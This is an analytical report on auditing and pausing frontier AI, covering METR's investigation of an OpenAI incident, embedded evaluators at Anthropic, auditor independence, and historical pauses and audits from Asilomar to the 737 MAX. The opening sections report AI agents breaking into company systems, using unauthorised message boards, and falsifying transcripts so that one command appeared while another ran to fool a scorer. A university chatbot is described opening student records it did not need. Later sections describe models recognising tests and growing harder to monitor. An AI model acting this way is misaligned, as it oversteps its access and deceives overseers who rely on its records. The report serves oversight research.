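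Some agents also learned to falsify their records, so that one command appeared in the transcript while another ran. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it spotted were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning indicated that they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

### What the investigators could see

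Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read agents' unedited reasoning, which the public couldn't have done.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they noted how incomplete this set was, OpenAI gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. They then picked 100 random messages from the board, looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. This check was important because all the data came from the company under investigation. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

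OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good. METR could establish in great detail what the agents did in one week, but readers would have had to rely on OpenAI to know whether it had since become safe.

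OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's account. It examines why the existing safeguards failed and says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings. METR didn't see the report before publication or try to confirm its claims.

### Reaching the testing stage

According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. An outside tester who waited for a finished product would not have tested it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, has a stake in the conclusion because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator,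 but the incident supports the conclusion well.

Anna August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) describes the same gap on a much smaller scale. A university hired August, who audits AI systems for a living, to examine a chatbot that answered students' questions about things like the academic calendar. She found that it had started opening students' personal records, which it didn't need, though it did nothing further with them. The university's engineers fixed the fault once they saw the access logs, but nobody officially recorded it, because no rule required it and it was nobody's job.

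August calls this a near miss. She asks every client for records of such events, and most have none. The EU's rules on reporting serious incidents wouldn't have covered it, because they apply only to high-risk systems, don't take effect until December 2027 and exclude events that harm nobody. The university learned of the problem only because it had chosen to invite an auditor.

August doesn't expect a pause, because no company or country can risk stopping first. She proposes three legal requirements that don't involve slowing development. Developers would have to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their released products.

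Registration would have done little about the Hugging Face attack unless the law counted internal use as deployment, because OpenAI didn't plan to deploy the prototype. The other two requirements fit the case better. According to August, OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble weeks before outsiders learned of it. If OpenAI had faced a deadline for reporting near misses, regulators might have heard about the message boards before July. The Decoder reports a related proposal from METR that companies log every incident in which agents clearly defy their developers' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth.

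However, a reporting rule needs a sensible threshold. August writes that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If regulators received 30,000 reports and spent an hour on each, 15 people working 2,000 hours a year would need a year to read them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let such a team into Anthropic, and on October 15 the company said it had begun doing so. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The company gave up the right to veto METR's findings but kept the right to remove information in categories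 set in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. All three work at METR, but they had started before the new terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing from it.

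With the deeper access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

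Anthropic could have blocked the review that was published in full, but could not block the one that lost much of its evidence. That can happen because evaluators who see more secrets have more to leave out. The company's reason for the removals is also a serious one for anyone who worries about a race. But deeper access gave the public a better-informed opinion with little more evidence to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly since METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

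In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly crossed by then.

### Who pays, and who is independent

An auditor who relies on a company for income has a reason to be lenient with it, as accountants did before the collapse of Enron. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that fees never depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few companies that an auditor would find it hard to stay below those levels. If its only clients were five of these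 companies paying equal fees, each would provide 20% of its income. It would need many other clients or another source of funding. Brundage and colleagues asked for progress by the end of 2026 on new ways to pay auditors.

METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It still needs companies' permission to investigate. Its investigators said that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

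*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same if held to that standard.

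METR's November reviews are some evidence against this criticism. In them, METR told the public that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning line and that the company had held back most of the best evidence. A captive auditor would have been unlikely to say either. But readers can't tell whether METR softened any of its criticism before publishing. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and Brundage and colleagues fear that a strict rule excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. They would instead bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

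### Too few people and too much to read

Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to hire specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. More people will help only if they know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

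The amount of material may be a harder problem. METR's 1,300 transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even if they averaged only a million tokens, they would total about a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them (1 billion ÷ 250 ÷ 60 ≈ 67,000 hours).

METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the attackers. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have caught a lie. For now, an auditor of a large incident has to rely on AI readers with these weaknesses or read only a tiny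 part of the evidence.

### Findings that expire

METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later. That is faster than many audits, but slow for an industry whose leading companies may be only a few months apart. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

One proposal is to check each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors might review its governance once or twice a year, look again after every major release or serious incident, and leave fast-changing settings to automatic monitoring. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if one of them changed. This would be better than a report with no expiry date, but difficult to run because nobody has agreed how big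 a change has to be before the auditor must come back.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when tested undermines outside testing more than a full audit, because auditors can look at more than test results. They can read records of how models behave during training and internal work, where nobody has set up a safety test. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to keep auditors' questions or train on them, so that models can't learn them.

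The Hugging Face transcripts show that such records can reveal attempts to deceive. The agents knew that a scorer would judge them and worked hard to fool it, yet they wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Auditors can't count on agents continuing to do this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

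### The power to stop a release

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges thinks the comparison fails because a bank supervisor has the state's authority, whereas Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Under the October terms, Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, which answers part of this objection, but Anthropic wrote those terms and no law required them.

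Auditors in other industries often can't stop a product either. They publish a finding, and customers, investors, insurers or regulators decide how to respond. Brundage and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI, in which private auditors do the audits while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. This arrangement works best when a bad report would reduce the company's sales. It works less well for a model that the company uses only internally, because that model has no customers.

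A company could also bind itself to an if-then commitment that gives the auditor the final say on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Otherwise the company that promises to act can also decide whether it has to. When METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, it could say so publicly, but it couldn't make Anthropic act.

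## How have past pauses and audits worked in practice?

Scientists, companies and governments have tried both pauses and audits, mostly outside AI. Biologists halted certain genetic experiments in 1974, the US government froze funding for some virus research in 2014, and thousands of people asked AI companies to pause in 2023. As for audits, researchers in India ran a randomised experiment on pollution auditors, New York City made employers audit their hiring software, and Boeing employees helped certify the company's 737 MAX.

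Four questions apply to each case: whether people complied, whether they did anything differently as a result, whether safety improved, and how closely the case resembles frontier AI. People can comply with a ban without changing what they do, if they weren't going to do the banned thing anyway.

### The scientists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned to object, and Berg postponed that step after asking other colleagues. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) tells the story in detail. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main American funder, during much of the political fight that followed.

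Within two years, a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms, and the worry spread beyond one laboratory. In April 1974 Berg met six colleagues at MIT to decide what to do. In a report that July, they asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could carry it into new cells. They also asked scientists to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. All other experiments could continue. The group called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed.

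The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this moratorium as "universally observed", even though many scientists protested. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim depends on the lack of known violations. But biologists had little reason to cheat, because they earned credit by publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

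The compliance is more impressive because the field was fiercely competitive. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was one of the six colleagues at MIT. According to Fredrickson, Watson had confronted a young NIH scientist three years earlier over his reluctance to share some potentially hazardous viruses, and had listed ways to force him to hand them over.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. After a seven-month pause, they agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the likely hazard. Behaviour changed afterwards. Before then, biologists had handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug as protection. In 1976 the NIH issued safety guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

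It is much harder to say whether the moratorium prevented any harm. No known epidemic came from this research, but the danger may have been small from the start, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The scientists' agreement also didn't settle the matter for everyone else. Towns, states and Congress drafted bills to control the research, opponents asked courts to forbid it, and Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations.

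Berg's group asked for a pause in work that its own members did or might soon do. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the company that grew out of the work, started in 1976. A biologist at the time had to make work public to be rewarded for it. Frontier AI developers already earn large revenues from their models and don't need to publish their methods to benefit from them, so a company that secretly kept training would still be rewarded.

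### A pause in government money

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily transmitted between mammals. People often call this gain-of-function research. Officials also asked scientists already funded to do this work to stop voluntarily while the government assessed the risks and wrote a policy.

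The government could secure compliance more easily than in 1974 because it controlled the funds. The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency later let ten of them resume. Some of the exempted projects studied MERS, which was killing people at the time, and scientists argued that stopping them would delay work on treatments. So officials had to decide case by case which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH ruled that it did not cover certain experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses, in a project involving a laboratory in Wuhan. Politicians and scientists were still disputing that ruling years later.

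The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. The review was a lasting change in procedure, although it covered only a few projects in its first years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy.

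There is little evidence about whether the pause made anyone safer. It was partly a response to a series of accidents in government laboratories in 2014, in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Halting gain-of-function experiments would not have prevented these failures in handling and storage, but it did reduce the number of dangerous viruses that a similar accident could release.

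The pause bound only people who relied on US government money. Foreign governments and private funders could keep funding the research. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government that wanted to pause their work in a similar way would have to control something else they need, such as chips.

### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter also called for audits. The laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check compliance.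 More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, which is one of the best-known calls for a pause.

No leading laboratory announced that it would pause. In April, Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In May, Google said it was training Gemini. It released the model in December and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

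If OpenAI trained no stronger model before the end of September, it did what the signatories asked without agreeing to anything, and possibly without changing its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that most people in a debate on pausing AI that year expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway. If they were right, a six-month pause would have barely delayed the companies and done very little to help safety researchers.

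The organisers of that debate could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause, even though many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander argues that the pause was a watered-down compromise, and that people signed the letter to show support for one of the stronger or more carefully timed proposals behind it.

For their interview study *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause. Relatively few of those who answered were mainly worried that AI would wipe out humanity. Many were more concerned about how fast Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were competing, and many doubted that the pause would happen or achieve much. Those who answered may not represent the other signatories, but the findings suggest that not every signature should be counted as support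 for a halt or agreement with the doomer framing.

The letter did not bring about a pause, whatever its effect on public debate and on governments. It is weak evidence about what a binding pause would do, since nobody tried one. But it does show that a call for a voluntary pause can fail even when the pause would involve only a few identifiable companies and last for a fixed time.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

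The best evidence on audits comes from factories. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to pay a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

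Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audit system produced largely worthless information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half under new rules:

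- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

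With a one-in-five chance of a recheck on each visit, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have about an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

To see how honest the ordinary auditors were, the researchers also had engineers remeasure pollution at some of the other plants. The clearest sign of cheating was the number of readings that fell just below the legal limit. For particles in the air, the shares between 75% and 100% of the limit were:

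| | According to auditors | According to independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| **Plants under the old rules** | 73% | 19% |
| **Plants under the new rules** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 80%, to about 5%. Some cheating seems to have continued, given the 39% in the table.

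In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old rules and the new ones, which changed who paid them. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the experiment did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is relevant to the argument about METR and Anthropic, which often focuses on whether the people involved are trustworthy, because the terms of the job greatly affected what the same firm reported.

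About six months after the last audits, researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air was too small to distinguish from chance. However, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell by almost half, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

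The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely, so plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with more than 70% when a plant exceeded it tenfold.

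The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so we can't tell from it how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus had some effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

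In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither the plant nor the regulator could choose the auditor. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, attributes the change partly to unusual local conditions. A court had ordered the original audits, the regulator had helped design the experiment, and even the factories and auditors agreed that the old system didn't work. AI companies and their auditors do not yet operate under similar conditions.

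Pollution audits closely resemble AI audits in their incentives, but much less in how they measure results. Two engineers with the same equipment can expect similar readings from the same chimney ten days apart, while two teams testing whether a model would resist shutdown may disagree about what to measure. Reducing pollution is also useful even when some plants keep breaking the law, but a single failure by one AI developer could be the catastrophe that the audit was meant to prevent.

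### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. The law doesn't forbid biased software, but its supporters expected publicity to push employers towards fairer tools.

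For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit report they could find up to November 2024. They found only 44, from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies and from some smaller ones.

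These numbers don't show that most employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people, so two employers can use the same software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the Cornell researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

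The published results were suspiciously good. US regulators look more closely at hiring when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below that level. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Publishing a bad result could give evidence to people who wanted to sue the employer. The fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day per violation, and an employer would face it only if someone noticed that the audit was missing.

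*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules don't specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. Most employers rent the software from a company the city has no power over, so even a willing auditor often can't examine the program or the data behind it.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this made hiring fairer is unknown. The people who replaced the software may also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish an audit of them.

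New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and called it ineffective in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while state reviewers found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The reviewers also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

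The city accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to looking for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigating the ones the state had found. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, given how few complaints could get through. Resources may be less of a constraint now. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns businesses that the city department has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, which could eventually change how it enforces the hiring law.

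The city asked companies to decide whether a vague technical definition applied to them. A frontier developer has the same freedom if it decides for itself whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, so in this respect the law resembles early AI regulation more closely than the Gujarat case does. But the harm is very different, because bias in hiring affects many people a little at a time and researchers can measure it from ordinary records.

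### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation has much stricter rules, and a regulator that can ground a plane. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees had a duty to represent the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries, which made them less independent than the auditors in Gujarat or New York.

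The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond to a fault like this within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

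The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. It had the power to refuse, but lacked the information that would have given it a reason to. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with US prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software. As a result, the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became very safe, so one terrible failure doesn't prove that delegation never works. But engineers could also learn from thousands of flights a day during those decades, and investigators could usually find out why a plane had crashed. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and a loss-of-control accident might leave nobody able to investigate.

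Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash, when 346 people had died in the two crashes. The US grounding lasted 20 months and ended when the FAA approved new software and pilot training. It was a far more effective pause than the one proposed in the 2023 letter, because airlines couldn't fly the planes in secret and everyone knew what Boeing had to fix.

### What the successful cases had in common

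| Case | Did people comply? | Did behaviour change? | Did safety improve? | Largest difference from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–75** | Apparently everyone | Yes, laboratories adopted precautions | Unknown, the danger may have been small | Scientists had to publish to benefit |
| **Gain-of-function, 2014–17** | Largely, with many exemptions | Yes, through a new review | Unknown | The government paid for the work |
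| **AI letter, 2023** | No leading laboratory agreed to pause | No clear change | No sign of it | None, but nobody tried the pause |
| **Gujarat audits, 2009–10** | Most plants filed audits | Yes, auditors lied much less | Yes, mainly at the dirtiest plants | Pollution is easy to measure |
| **New York hiring audits, from 2023** | Impossible to tell | A little, some employers dropped the tools | Unknown | The harm is gradual |
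| **Boeing 737 MAX** | On paper | Too little | No, two planes crashed | Long experience of flights and accidents |

Both pauses that took effect involved few decision-makers and work that was hard to hide. In 1974, the scientists worked in a small field and depended on publication, and in 2014 one government controlled the grants. Both pauses also came with a plan for what would follow. Berg's group promised a meeting early the next year, and US officials promised a policy. The 2023 letter specified a minimum length but no agreed test for what should happen afterwards.

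Frontier AI already has few leading companies, and the letter gave them a rough timetable, so those two conditions can't be enough. The condition of visible activity wasn't met, because outsiders can't easily see a training run. Most of the people who signed in 2023 also didn't control the work they wanted paused, whereas Berg's colleagues could stop their own experiments and the White House could stop its own payments.

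Three cases are too few to tell which of these conditions matters most, and all three concern pauses that were short or never began. In the 2023 debate, according to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett cited supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. David Manheim, who supported a moratorium on some AI, pointed to successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Different examples could make pauses look more durable, or harder to end.

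The evidence on audits is better but still comes mainly from one experiment. Gujarat paid auditors independently of the plants, assigned them at random and checked their work, and its regulator could shut a plant down. New York required auditors to be independent but let employers choose and pay them, and rarely checked their work. The FAA had more power than either, but relied on people whose careers were at Boeing. These contrasts fit the idea that an audit needs both honest information and someone able to act on it, though the three systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

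Parts of the Gujarat system could transfer to AI. A common fund could pay auditors, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Random assignment would be harder with so few auditors and developers. If there were only three qualified auditors, a company would still meet each one often, and each would have reason to stay on good terms with it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a small market may have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

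The regulator's power to act may be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy for AI. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but it usually spared plants that were only slightly over the pollution limit, and those plants hardly improved. If AI regulators punished only the most extreme violations, developers would probably learn to keep their violations just small enough to avoid punishment.

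## Can audits and a slowdown be parts of one plan?

Companies that pause need inspectors to confirm that their rivals have stopped too. Auditors can find that a model is dangerous, but the finding changes little unless the company must act on it, which may mean halting work on the model. Since 2023, several people have tried to combine inspection and stopping in a single plan.

The quality of an inspection can decide whether a company pauses. Suppose a company will pause once it is at least 80% sure that its rival has paused, and it starts out 50% sure. An inspector who would catch a secret training run half the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing at the rival. The company is now 67% sure (0.5 ÷ 0.75), so it carries on. If the inspector would catch nine secret runs in ten, finding nothing makes the company 91% sure (0.5 ÷ 0.55), and it pauses.

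Carlsmith says safe development depends on evaluating risk, restraining capabilities and making progress on safety. Audits help with evaluation, and a slowdown gives researchers time to make that progress. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests how one company could combine the two. The company would limit how fast it develops AI, and a responsible outsider would have to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Rivals would then have some assurance that the company was behaving responsibly.

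### What developers promised about stopping

The if-then commitments that Painter describes were an early attempt at such a plan. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have published safety frameworks of this kind.

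Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first such plan. In it, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In the comments under Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay on pausing, one reader called the conditions for a pause very clear. Another replied that Anthropic hadn't said how long a pause would last or what would end it.

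Later versions weakened the promise. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. In February 2026, in the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop on its own. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. It still said it would delay development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

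Anthropic argued that stopping while less careful rivals went ahead could make the world less safe, and the earlier calculation about stopping alone shows that this can be true. But the halt was the part of the commitment that made test results binding. After a worrying result, the 2026 version obliges the company more to explain itself than to stop.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed all twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, point out that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. This makes the frameworks' wording more important, because a company that is legally required to follow its own framework can change its legal duties by revising the document.

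### Coordinated pausing

A company that stops alone loses ground, so an alternative is for one company's failed test to stop everyone. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones.
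3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released and withhold related research so that nobody could copy the dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett think the threshold for resuming should perhaps be stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests.

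This pause would begin only when somebody found a specific danger, unlike the moratorium in the 2023 letter. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who can enforce it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
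|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | A developer can run the tests in a way that lets its models pass |
| **Pausing agreement** | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
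| **Mutual auditor** | One auditor for every developer | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| **Pausing requirements** | An outside auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Legislators have to pass a law first |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest to achieve and the least desirable. They find the mutual auditor especially promising as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. It could also help with competition law, because each company could sign a separate contract with the auditor. Rivals who agreed among themselves to stop making a product might look like a cartel.

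Any version needs a threshold for failure, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. Requiring more evidence before a pause means fewer needless pauses but more missed dangers. Suppose the companies together test 20 models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of failing a harmless model. The chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause each year is then about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). If a model has to fail two independent tests to trigger a pause, that chance falls below 1%. But if each test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, requiring two failures lowers the detection rate to 64%.

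The mutual auditor also works only if it has no competitors. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would enter the market unless the law kept them out. A developer could then look for an auditor respectable enough to satisfy the public but lenient enough to approve its models, and auditors would have a reason to lower their standards to win clients. If an auditor did order a halt, its client might sue over the lost profits.

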